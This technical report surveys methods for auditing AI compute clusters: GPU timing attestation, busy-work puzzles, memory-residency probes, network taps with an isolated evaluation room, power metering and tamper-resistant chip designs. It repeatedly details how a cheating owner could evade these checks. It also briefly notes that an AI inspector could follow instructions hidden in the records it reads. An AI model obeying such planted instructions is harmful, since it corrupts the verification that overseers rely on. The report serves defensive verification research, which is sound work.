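| Version | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time on the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.494 s | 99% | 22 s / 102 s |
| Fixed code with one extra instruction | 0.498 s | 98% | 22 s / 102 s |
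| Self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 10 s / 47 s |
| Self-modifying code with an inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The time limit for the fixed code was 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. About 0.5% of honest runs would exceed it and have to start again. With one useless instruction added to the 428-instruction loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds. That was only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, but enough for the check to detect the change.

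But this version lacks the self-modifying code that is meant to stop an attacker from using a clean copy. The A100 keeps recent instructions in a cache and doesn't update the cache when a program rewrites them. To force the GPU to reload them, the program has to be larger than the cache, and the GPU then spends a quarter of its capacity waiting for instructions. An attacker could hide extra work in that wait. The inner loop fills that time, but each check then takes the CPU 8 to 39 minutes, which the researchers consider impractical. They suggest that NVIDIA add an instruction to clear the cache.

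The challenge's security also depends on how well its code is optimized. The hand-optimized program ran about 230% faster than the same code from NVIDIA's assembler. A time limit based on the assembler's version would have left an attacker with the faster program more than half the time to spare.

Once the key is in place, SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time of kernels that take longer than 14 milliseconds, not counting encryption, but many kernels in AI models finish much faster than that. The test model was a small network with about 80,000 weights. Supporting AI frameworks such as TensorFlow remains an open problem.

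### SAGE when the owner is the suspect

Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE to stop a remote attacker who controls the host's software but can't touch the hardware. In an audit, the suspect owns the hardware, and this undermines SAGE's three main assumptions to different degrees.

The scheme assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's model and clock speed. The researchers call this practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, but the assumption fails when an untrusted owner does, because the owner could install a faster GPU or raise the clock speed. If the chip ran 1% faster than the verifier believed, the checksum would finish in 0.489 seconds, 7 milliseconds before the limit. That would leave enough time for about two extra instructions in every round of the loop.

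The enclave is also much weaker against an owner. SAGE's threat model excludes physical attacks on the CPU, and Monfared and colleagues cite TEE.fail, a low-cost attack from 2025 that taps a server's memory bus. An owner who could break into the enclave or slow its clock could make it approve any answer. A verifier could replace the enclave with its own small computer next to the GPU, but would then have to protect that computer from the owner.

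SAGE's most plausible assumption is that the firmware is trustworthy, at least for a verifier that trusts NVIDIA. SAGE also assumes that attackers won't use undocumented GPU functions, and its memory protection relies on a guarantee that covers only CUDA's own interfaces. Yan and colleagues moved data to a GPU without any CUDA call, so an owner may be able to bypass that protection.

SAGE also fits an audit poorly because its user chooses the kernel and wants it to run untouched, whereas an audited company writes its own kernels, so the enclave would need a list of approved kernels. Even then, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out, SAGE doesn't cover the CPU program that decides what to launch. An approved kernel that leaves part of the GPU unused would also leave room for a hidden job, so Ivanov and colleagues require kernels that use the whole GPU. A language model often can't do that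 while generating text, because the GPU's arithmetic circuits have to wait for memory.

SAGE could still be useful alongside NVIDIA's confidential mode, as its designers propose. An attacker who stole a device key would also need a machine fast enough to compute the checksum in time. Both methods would still depend on NVIDIA's firmware.

### Three puzzles that measure how busy a GPU is

Monfared and colleagues address the harder case where neither the host nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. Their probes run alongside the company's normal work rather than taking over the GPU, and a slow answer suggests that something else is using the same circuits. Three of the four probes are puzzles that the GPU has to solve repeatedly.

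In a hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input that, when hashed together with a random value from the verifier, gives a result below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the GPU makes *R* attempts per second, the search takes on average

1 ÷ (*R* × *p*) seconds

The puzzle uses Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to hand the work to CPUs or specialized chips. Solving times vary widely because the search depends on luck, but averaging over *n* puzzles reduces the relative error to about 1/√*n*. If the company diverts 10% of the GPU's capacity, the average time rises by 11%. The verifier needs about 1,000 solved puzzles to detect that increase with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

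The run times of verifiable delay functions vary much less. The GPU starts with a number *g* and squares it *T* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. Every squaring needs the previous result, so more threads don't speed up a single chain. Only someone who knows the prime factors of *N* can take a shortcut.

The verifier can check the result *y* without repeating the squarings. A hash of the puzzle and its result determines a prime number *q*. The company divides 2^*T* by *q* and raises *g* to the whole part of the quotient, which gives a proof π. If *r* is the remainder of the division, then

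π^*q* × *g*^*r* = *y* (again keeping only the remainder after division by *N*)

For example, squaring 2 three times gives 4, 16 and 256. Dividing 2^*T* = 8 by *q* = 3 gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 2. The proof is 2² = 4, and it passes the check because 4³ × 2² = 256. The puzzles in the contention test used about a million squarings. A CPU core is often faster than a GPU thread at a single chain, so the probe has to run many chains at once to favour a GPU.

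Neither puzzle uses the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI models. For tensor cores, Monfared and colleagues use a puzzle in which the GPU derives two matrices from a random seed, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash isn't below the target, the GPU moves on to the next seed. With 32,768 rows per matrix, each attempt takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier confirms the winning product with Freivalds' check, which requires the entire product matrix, or 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

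The fourth probe tests whether data is still in the GPU's memory. The table compares all four, as measured beside running language models:

| Probe | Main resource tested | GPU | Effect of a language model | Power cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Memory and general-purpose circuits | T4 | Slower answers, more so with 7 billion parameters than with 1.1 billion | Continuous load |
| Delay function | General-purpose circuits | T4 | Slower answers if the model uses the same circuits | Continuous load |
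| Matrix puzzle | Tensor cores | H100 | Slower answers, more so with larger models | Continuous load |
| Memory residency | HBM | H100 | Late answer if the model pushes out the test data | Negligible |

In ten-minute tests, the continuous puzzles clearly raised the GPU's power draw and reduced how many tokens per second the language models produced. The residency probe ran only at random moments and barely affected either, but it occupied a large part of the memory.

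Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, rather than full adversarial resistance or proofs". They didn't set time limits for particular GPUs or measure how often the probes would raise a false alarm or miss a hidden job. The charts show that language models shift the answer times, a necessary first step, but not how well the probes would work against a company that adapts to them.

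A slow answer also doesn't reveal what the GPU was working on. If users send the approved model more requests in the evening, the puzzle answers slow down just as they would if the GPU were running hidden training. The verifier would therefore need to know the declared load at every moment, or use the puzzles only while the company says a GPU is idle.

Puzzles would be more informative if they filled idle time, because an idle GPU should solve them at full speed. A night-time training run would then slow the answers, unless the company had faster code or other GPUs to solve the puzzles. In the running example, the cluster had 288,000 idle GPU-hours in a month. Filling all of them with puzzles would use about 200 megawatt-hours, at 700 watts per GPU.

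### Testing whether data is still in memory

In the residency probe, the verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's HBM. Because the data is random, the company can't compress it or recompute it from a short formula. At an unpredictable time, the verifier sends a random number, and the GPU must return a hash that depends on this number and on data scattered throughout the block. If the company has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over the slower host-GPU link.

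The extra delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of that link. Suppose the probe reads 16 gigabytes, the link carries 64 gigabytes per second and the HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, roughly the nominal speeds for an H100:

From the host: 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 seconds

From HBM: 16 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.005 seconds

These figures cover only the transfer. The hashing takes extra time in both cases.

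Monfared and colleagues tested the probe on an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block. Across 550 measurements, answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in host memory. By the same formula, moving all 60 gigabytes over a 64-gigabyte-per-second link would take about 0.94 seconds. If the measured gap was not much above 350 milliseconds, the probe may have read only part of the block. The researchers could still detect the difference when a remote machine sent the challenge. When they ran Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large for the GPU's memory, part of the block moved to host memory and the answers were visibly late.

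The probe shows that memory is occupied, but it measures little of what the arithmetic circuits are doing. If the approved model takes up 60 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes and the verifier fills another 16 with random data, only 4 gigabytes remain for a hidden job. Across 1,000 GPUs that adds up to 4 terabytes, and the company could also unload the approved model at night to free more memory. Filling more of the memory would leave less room for a hidden job, but also less for users' requests.

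The timing of the challenges also matters. Monfared and colleagues wait a random time between zero and two minutes after each challenge, with every length equally likely, and see no practical advantage in other schedules. Under that schedule, a company that moved the block out right after a challenge and used the memory for 12 seconds would face a 10% risk of another challenge in that time. If the average wait were the same but the risk were constant at every moment, that figure would be 18%. Either schedule would probably catch a company that did this after every challenge all night, but the second would do so sooner.

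### Network delay, spare GPUs and faster code

Small delays are hard to interpret over long distances. If the company moves only 1.6 of the 16 gigabytes to host memory, the answer arrives about 25 milliseconds late, a delay that a busy long-distance connection could also cause. Averaging over many challenges reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the company deliberately slows its network while the verifier is measuring the normal delay. The company could later remove the added delay and use that time to cheat.

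SAGE is also hard to use remotely, because one extra instruction adds only about 4 milliseconds to a half-second run. A remote verifier could lengthen the checksum run so that the same instruction adds more time, but this would also give the company time to forward the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere. If a run takes 10 seconds, a GPU that is 1% faster saves 100 milliseconds, enough for a round trip over a considerable distance. Ivanov and colleagues therefore put the verifier on the same machine and recommend a time limit too tight for a network round trip. At the settings they tested, however, the limit is about 2 milliseconds above the average, and a message to the next rack and back usually takes well under 1 millisecond, so an identical GPU there could answer in time.

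How much a spare GPU helps the company depends on the length of the challenge. If a puzzle occupies a GPU all night, each spare can cover for only one declared GPU, and the company gains nothing because it could have run the hidden job on the spare. This is still the problem of an undeclared second cluster, which no timing challenge can solve. A residency challenge lasts only milliseconds, so one spare H100 could hold four 16-gigabyte blocks and answer for four GPUs. If the verifier challenged all four at once, the spare would take about 20 milliseconds to read the blocks instead of 5, but network variation could hide the difference. Larger blocks are a better defence because a spare has room for only one 60-gigabyte block.

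Nobody has shown that the programs behind these time limits are the fastest possible. If the company's code for a hash puzzle is 20% faster than the verifier's, the GPU can meet the required rate with 17% of its time left. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) raises a similar objection to Pioneer and SWATT, two CPU systems that SAGE builds on, calling such methods largely heuristic because they set no formal limit on how much work an attacker can hide. Ivanov and colleagues mention Gligor and Woo's method, which has provable guarantees, but adapting it to GPUs remains future work.

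The matrix puzzle has a shortcut that doesn't need faster arithmetic. The verifier has to accept products with small rounding errors, so the company could compute a single product, change its last digits repeatedly and hash each version until a hash falls below the target. This would take far less work than multiplying new matrices for every attempt. Exact arithmetic in a finite field, which Monfared and colleagues mention as a remedy for rounding errors, would also close this loophole, but the puzzle would then no longer test the same work that running AI models requires.

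Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on how a GPU model rounds, to make it harder to use other hardware. The GPU runs a fixed calculation, and its rounding errors become a key that scrambles the block of test data. The fingerprint can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, which the researchers accept. Because the calculation never changes, the company could also run it once on the right model and reuse the result on any other machine.

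In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) try to recognize an individual chip by its timing. Their program measures how many clock cycles each SM takes to reach different parts of the memory. On an RTX 5090 under full load, these timings typically varied by only 0.09 cycles over six hours. The measurements also revealed differences in design. An H200's SMs fall into two groups of 66, and each group takes 31 extra cycles to reach the other's half of the memory system, while a V100 has no such division.

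Such a pattern could expose a spare GPU or a relay, but only if two chips of the same model have measurably different patterns. In the published comparison, a classifier perfectly distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different models. For evidence that chips of the same model differ, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier studies. They designed the method for a customer who runs the measuring program on a rented GPU. An owner who controls that program could save a genuine pattern and send it from another machine, and Alpay and Alpay limit the method's guarantee to cooperative hosts.

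## Monitoring GPUs from outside the chip

Timing challenges still need the GPU to run the verifier's program. The verifier can instead treat the GPU and its server as an untrusted box and record everything that enters or leaves it. The company could still run a forbidden job inside the box, but would have to get the result out past the recording equipment.

Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, bases an entire audit on this idea. It groups a few hundred GPUs into a pod, a set of servers with fast links between them. All communication between a pod and the outside world must pass through network taps. In the running example, the company's 1,000 GPUs would form about four pods.

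### One request on its way through the tap

Suppose a user sends the approved model a question. The tap handles it in six steps:

1. The question reaches the pod over an optical fibre. A splitter, which consists of glass strands fused together, sends a copy of the light to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It can't tell where the question begins or ends, because other users' requests, file transfers and administrators' sessions travel over the same fibre.
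3. The GPUs compute the answer. It leaves over the same link, and the tap hashes it too.
4. The hashes leave the tap on another fibre. A second splitter gives the company and the verifier identical copies, and both store them with the time of arrival.
5. The company computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent the verifier nothing else.
6. The company keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

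The verifier uses the manifest only to choose what to check. A later check can show whether an entry is true, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest.

A tap that only copies light can't remove hidden signals from the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues therefore combine passive splitters with an active tap, which receives each packet, removes any way to hide data in its header, and sends it on. An earlier version of their paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), calls the combination a Secure Gateway Device.

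### Opening the record in an isolated room

Weeks later, the verifier picks the hash that covers this question. The evaluation takes place inside the company's data centre, in a room with no other network connection, so the records never leave the building.

1. The verifier sends the chosen hash into the room through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The company supplies the matching traffic, its manifest entry and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
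3. Computers in the room reassemble the packets into a question and an answer, and check them against the hash and the manifest.
4. They run the declared model on the question and compare the results with the recorded answer.
5. They check the job against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
6. They compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves over a fibre that both sides can read. For a job without problems, the result can simply repeat the hash.

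The room contains at least three separate sets of computers. The company trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. The room could be as small as three server racks.

Repeating a large model's work requires fast hardware, which is too complex for anyone to secure fully. Each party therefore pairs a fast machine with a small, simple computer it trusts. The small computer sends the fast one the question but not the company's recorded result, so a compromised fast machine can't produce a matching result without doing the computation.

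Some rules concern what people use a model for, and software can't check these by comparing numbers. Cankaya suggests that an AI model could read the records in the room and give a verdict. In one existing protocol, Agentic Witnessing, the AI inspector can only return "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. The inspector could still misjudge a record or follow instructions hidden in it.

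### Simple taps, flexible evaluation

The tap has to keep up with live traffic while it handles the company's secrets. A fixed circuit that only sorts packets and computes hashes can do this without software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. The evaluation needs complex software, but it can run slowly on a small sample.

This separation also lets the verifier recheck old records with better software. To avoid being caught, a company that cheats today would have to predict what next year's software can detect. This requires the company to keep its records, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier may ask for them.

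Splitters let each side check what the other's devices send:

| Device | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's tap | It sends company secrets along with the hashes | The company computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic |
| The verifier's transmitter | It hides a signal in the light or its timing | The company converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and changes the timing |
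| The company's converter | It alters or drops hashes | A splitter returns the converted signal to the verifier's device for comparison |
| The data diode | It lets signals through in the wrong direction | The company watches both ends through splitters |

Both sides still have to trust the splitters and diodes, but these contain no digital logic and are much easier to inspect than a chip. An inspector can examine the fused glass under a microscope. If a part needs a destructive test, the inspector can replace it with a spare and test the original in a laboratory.

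### Why the premises need guards

The taps are useful only if the company has no other way to communicate with a pod. Hashes can't prove that, so the design relies on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check seals, splitters and diodes at random.

Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals as an extra layer of protection, because full assurance against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future without guards. The company also has to worry that the verifier could recruit a guard or inspector, so it may insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

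Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and sound, and affects the current in its power cables. In principle, any of these could carry data past a tap. Shielded enclosures and filters weaken such signals, and jammers mask them with noise. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden communication below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate it.

At 1 kilobit per second, 100 gigabytes of model weights would take 25 years to leave the pod, but about 11 megabytes of text could leave every day. The limit is therefore much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the pod than at stopping someone from using it for short answers.

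The isolated room needs stricter protection because the verifier's own programmable computers handle the company's weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room is small, so the company can guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

### An inference pod and a training cluster

The amount of traffic depends on where the verifier draws the boundary. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, estimates it for a pod of 256 NVIDIA GPUs that serves a language model. Based on figures from the AI developer DeepSeek, such a pod generates about 385,000 tokens per second. The formatting around each token brings it to about 250 bytes:

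385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

An ordinary 10-gigabit network card could handle this traffic. For the company's four pods, a month of traffic would fill about 1 petabyte, most of it repetitive formatting that compresses well. If the taps computed one 32-byte hash per megabyte, the verifier would need to store only about 32 gigabytes.

Training produces far more traffic between pods. Each pod works on part of the training data, and the pods constantly exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights should change. In Cankaya's example, a pod's links to the others have a capacity of

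8 switches × 64 ports × 400 gigabits per second = 204.8 terabits per second

This is about 266,000 times the inference pod's estimated traffic. Recording everything at full speed would take 2.2 exabytes of storage a day, which is not feasible.

The verifier could draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, so that the gradients never cross it. It would then see the data that enters and the model that leaves, but would have less evidence of what happened in between. It could instead put splitters on every link between pods and use an optical switch to select links at random for recording. A sample of 0.01% would be about 20 gigabits per second, which a single device could process. Any transfer could be checked, although the tap would record very few.

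| Traffic | Speed per pod | What the taps record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | 0.77 gigabits per second | Everything | Less than 0.01% |
| To storage | About 3 terabits per second of tap capacity | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Over optical links between GPUs | Up to 204.8 terabits per second between pods | Random samples | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level |

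All of these figures are estimates. The storage taps would show which weights and training data a pod loads. They would cost more if the company had to replace its optical equipment first.

### Light, copper and encryption

A passive splitter takes light away from the live link. If it diverts 10%, the receiver loses

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels

plus up to about 0.3 decibels for imperfections and joints. By Cankaya's calculation, the single-mode fibre used over longer distances can usually tolerate this. The multimode fibre often used inside a pod mostly can't. Even on suitable fibre, some links already work with very little light to spare, so splitters would probably increase the failure rate across a large cluster.

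Network vendors already sell the basic parts. *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, a white paper by Crook and Carpenter from the glass manufacturer Corning, describes splitters for links at 400 gigabits per second. It is still unclear whether passive taps work reliably at the higher speeds of newer AI clusters, and the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design is studying this.

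Copper cables are a bigger obstacle, because nobody can split an electrical signal passively at these speeds. A tap would have to read the signal and send it again, or the vendor would have to build a copying function into the switch. NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs with copper inside one rack, and a growing share of the traffic between GPUs stays inside such racks.

Encryption can also make the recorded traffic useless. If the company holds the keys, it can hand them over in the isolated room. In confidential computing, however, the chips hide the keys from the company to protect its customers. The company may then be unable to explain its own traffic, so the verifier may have to require unencrypted traffic on tapped links.

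The two sides also have to decide what the tap hashes. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from every bit on the wire to only the content of the packets. A hash is useful only if the company can later reproduce its input bit for bit. Companies rarely keep packet headers, so either the company would have to start storing them or the tap would have to remove them before hashing.

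Another approach is to limit the heavy traffic instead of recording it. Training across many servers needs much more bandwidth between them than answering questions does. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* showed that a bandwidth limit can separate the two, and Amodo has built a prototype that limits traffic at the level of a server tray. Such a limit could keep a pod from joining a large training run, but it wouldn't show which model the pod serves.

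### Starting with an empty memory

A tap records what enters a pod after the tap is installed, but not what the pod already contained. If the verifier can confirm that the company has wiped the pod's memory, any later contents must have crossed the tap or been computed from data that did.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* tests a method that doesn't require trusting the company's hardware. The verifier sends a short random number, and the machine uses it to fill its memory with hashes that depend on one another. The verifier then asks for values from random locations. If the machine has deleted a value to make room for something else, it has to recompute a long chain of hashes to recover that value.

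The deadline for a reply must be too short for the processor to compute the chain in time. Amodo set the deadline at 1 millisecond. The processor in its tests computes 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in a millisecond, so Amodo designed the chain to need at least 65,536 hashes.

Wiping the working memory of a newer GB200 server tray would take about 43 minutes, an estimate scaled up from measurements on a machine with H200 GPUs. Disks are much slower. The test drive averaged 160 mebibytes per second, and at that rate 15 terabytes would take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would therefore take up about 0.4% of the cluster's time, or 14% if it included the disks. A small part of the memory, which Amodo hopes to keep below 1 gibibyte, would not be wiped because the machine needs it to run.

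### What power meters can distinguish

Power meters could help with the fourth audit question (did anything undeclared also run?), because a hidden job consumes electricity even if nothing leaves the pod. If the company declares its cluster idle but a meter shows it drawing hundreds of kilowatts, the company has to explain the discrepancy. Telling two busy clusters apart by their power draw is much harder.

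Cankaya's draft describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used an AI model to judge whether GPUs were training a model or running one, and how large that model was. The judgments were based on each chip's power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and how busy it was. The draft gives no accuracy figure. The result would also be weaker if the owner didn't cooperate, because software under the owner's control normally reports memory use, clock speed and how busy the chip is. The verifier could measure power and temperature with its own sensors, but would then have less information.

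Kimpson's current probe doesn't rely on the GPU's own reports, but Kimpson chose the declared work, the training that ran beside it, and how the two shared the chip. An owner with something to hide would make those choices to avoid detection, so the verifier can't assume that the test results would apply to that owner's GPUs.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that aims to infer the amount of computation on H100s with an error of at most 10%. The startup plans to use a management board that starts before the server's host processor and signs the power readings.

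Even if Lucid gets its error down to 10%, a constant error of that size on 1,000 GPUs could hide the work of 100 GPUs, or 72,000 GPU-hours in a month. Longer measurements reduce random errors but not a constant bias. A signature shows only that nobody changed a reading after the board recorded it, so the sensor and its wiring also need protection.

The radio and sound sensors in Cankaya's design raise an alarm if the servers emit suspicious signals that could carry data past the taps. They don't measure how much the GPUs compute.

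### Unexplained traffic and undeclared sites

Once the verifier has a complete record of what entered a pod, it should be able to recompute nearly everything that came out. Many of a language model's answers can be recomputed exactly. The same link also carries status messages, file transfers and the output of administrators' commands, which are harder to reproduce. Cankaya leaves open how much of this traffic companies can make reproducible, and how much work that would take their engineers.

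Packets cause a similar problem because an operating system may divide the same answer into packets differently each time it sends it. Storing the original packets makes it possible to match the hashes, but it doesn't rule out a malicious reason for the division. According to Cankaya, unpublished work has used special networking software to produce identical packets across several machines.

Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second of hidden communication, or about 1 megabyte a day, could remain after an active tap has cleaned the outside traffic. Nobody has checked the figure against traffic from a real data centre, and Cankaya calls it the most important unknown for judging whether taps on the outside links are enough.

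A commenter on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objects that strict reproducibility would push serious work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replies that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. That answers the technical part of the objection for inference, but the commenter is right that the scheme covers only declared clusters. To find undeclared ones, a verifier would need intelligence services, whistleblowers or records of chip sales.

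### Faults that look like cheating

The draft distinguishes three kinds of failed check:

- **The company can't produce a record that matches the hash.** It has failed the check outright.
- **The repeated computation gives a different result.** The company may have declared false settings or a different job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Someone has to investigate.
- **The computers in the isolated room disagree.** No result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

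Even the first case could have an innocent cause, such as a broken disk. Optical links are another likely source of faults. Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* explains that high speeds in AI clusters tighten signal margins, which makes the equipment more sensitive to dust, heat and mechanical stress.

Rare faults add up over many checks. If the verifier makes 3,200 checks a day and one in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons, an honest company will fail about ten checks a month. Treating each failure as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely excusing failures would let a cheater pass off violations as faults.

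Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system before they rely on it, so they know which faults are normal and how often they occur. A sudden increase in faults, or a cluster of them around one type of job, would be more suspicious than an isolated mismatch. The verifier could also check neighbouring records, since a random fault is unlikely to affect them all.

A deliberate failure in one of the verifier's computers also poses a risk to the company, because the missing result can send one bit of information out of the room. The draft proposes an agreed limit on such failures but leaves the investigation procedure to others because it is partly a political question.

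### The cost for a small and a large site

Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Taps on the outside links easily meet this target. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya allows for 100 times the estimated traffic and arrives at:

150 hashing devices × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

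A comparable data centre costs about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add roughly 0.01% to the cost. That percentage excludes the isolated room, the guards, the shielding and the storage for the company's records.

These costs matter more at a small site. At Cankaya's price of $12 million per pod, the company's four pods cost $48 million. If each of the three parties put one eight-GPU server in the isolated room, at the same price per GPU, the servers would cost about $1.1 million, or 2.3% of the cluster's price. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. If each costs $100,000 a year, that adds about 1% of the cluster's price every year.

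A site with 1,000 GPUs could therefore stay below 10% but would probably miss the 1% target. A very large data centre could spread the same costs over far more GPUs. The cost of shielding is harder to estimate, because workers assemble and test today's high-security power filters mostly by hand and in small numbers.

### What exists so far

Engineers have built many of the parts, but not a complete system:

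| Part | Current state |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use; the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices to record its traffic |
| Active tap that cleans packet headers | A research prototype on a programmable switch; no version in fixed circuits |
| Gateway with mutual checks (Cankaya and colleagues) | A schematic design |
| Exact recomputation | A prototype for one small language model |
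| Memory wipes (Amodo) | A working version on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and speed tests on an H200 machine |
| Isolated room with three parties' computers | A proposal, with simpler precedents in the inspection of nuclear warheads |
| Mass-produced shielding and jammers | A proposal |
| Procedure for investigating faults | Not yet written |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that would combine some of these parts. The firm is connecting taps to a rack of H200s and using DiFR, the method that accepts small rounding differences, to check the model's answers. The pilot should show how much real traffic the verifier can account for, but it doesn't test the verifier against an owner determined to defeat it.

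Lucid's testbed is meant to test GPU monitoring against a government-funded team that tries to break it. The testbed runs on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

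## Building the audit into the hardware

A verifier using network taps, power meters or timing challenges has to infer from outside the GPU what it did. A chip designed for audits could record its own work. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for this approach because proofs take a lot of computation and an owner can easily tamper with monitoring software.

Current GPUs already contain some of the parts an audit needs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that an NVIDIA GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors for managing the chip. Some of them run a unit that can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The table compares what an audit needs with what current GPUs have.

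| Part | Task in an audit | On current NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor | Run audit software that the owner can't replace | Management processors with closed firmware |
| Access to instructions and memory traffic | Link the code that ran to its data | Possible for the management processors |
| Protected log | Keep the record until the verifier asks for it | None for workloads |
| Signing keys | Tie each record to one chip | A private key in each GPU's fuses |
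| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Keep the owner away from the keys and wiring | Only the ordinary chip package |

### From verifiable claims to flexHEG

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, examined how AI developers could back up their claims with evidence. It recommended, among other things, that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chip save a hash of its memory at random moments. In a later audit, the developer would have to produce memory contents that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how each state led to the next.

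David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research funding agency, conceived flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Rival states may not agree on an inspector for their AI projects, so a device that both sides can examine would take the inspector's place. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents the first detailed design, which puts every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a security processor. An attempt to open the enclosure erases the secrets inside and permanently disables the chip.

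*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a less strict version. Several chips can share an enclosure, and disabling the chips is optional. An owner can also use the device only to prove claims, without rules that restrict the chips.

### The guarantee processor

The security processor in this design, now called the guarantee processor, checks the GPU's work on the spot and signs a certificate that the work met a particular rule. The company's weights and its users' requests never have to leave the device, so an isolated room for checking records would be largely unnecessary.

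The processor has to be simple enough for outsiders to inspect but fast enough to repeat some of the GPU's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest the speed of one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell GPU, which would be enough to repeat about one operation in 192. If the company falsified 1,000 operations of similar size, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (191/192)^1,000 ≈ 99.5%

as long as nobody could predict which operations the processor would pick.

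The processor also needs to receive the real data. Plugging it into a spare PCIe slot is the easiest way to add it, but data read from the GPU's memory would then pass through several other components on the way, and a skilled owner might be able to fake it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory this way.

They therefore prefer an interlock, a component on the main data path. All instructions and data must pass through it to reach the GPU, so the owner can't bypass it. The interlock can treat the GPU as a black box, which makes it easier to adapt to new models.

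An interlock close to the GPU's arithmetic circuits would see more, but it would also have to keep up with more traffic. If it encrypts everything that passes, nobody can read or change the data outside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work this takes by assuming 75 operations per byte and comparing the total with an H100's peak speed. For NVLink, the result is

900 billion bytes per second × 75 ÷ 1,980 trillion operations per second ≈ 3%

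| Traffic to encrypt | Speed on an H100 | Work, as a share of the GPU's peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| To and from high-bandwidth memory | 3 terabytes per second | 11% |
| Over NVLink to other GPUs | 900 gigabytes per second | 3% |
| Over PCIe towards the network | 128 gigabytes per second | 0.5% |

Dedicated circuits could do this work, so the GPU itself would not necessarily slow down by these amounts.

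Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a team outside the chip industry to build an interlock. Modern cards already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second and can read the GPU's memory. Data centre operators can also replace them, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. But NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so a job that fits on the 72 GPUs of one rack could run without sending its intermediate results through the interlock. The guarantee processor would then again depend on memory reads that the owner might fake.

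### Counting the computation behind one model

No single GPU can check a limit on the computation behind one model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the interlocks therefore pass a running count along with the data:

1. The owner restarts every GPU to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock starts a log with one entry, its own GPU's operation count, set to zero.
3. Whenever a GPU sends data to another, its interlock sends the whole log first.
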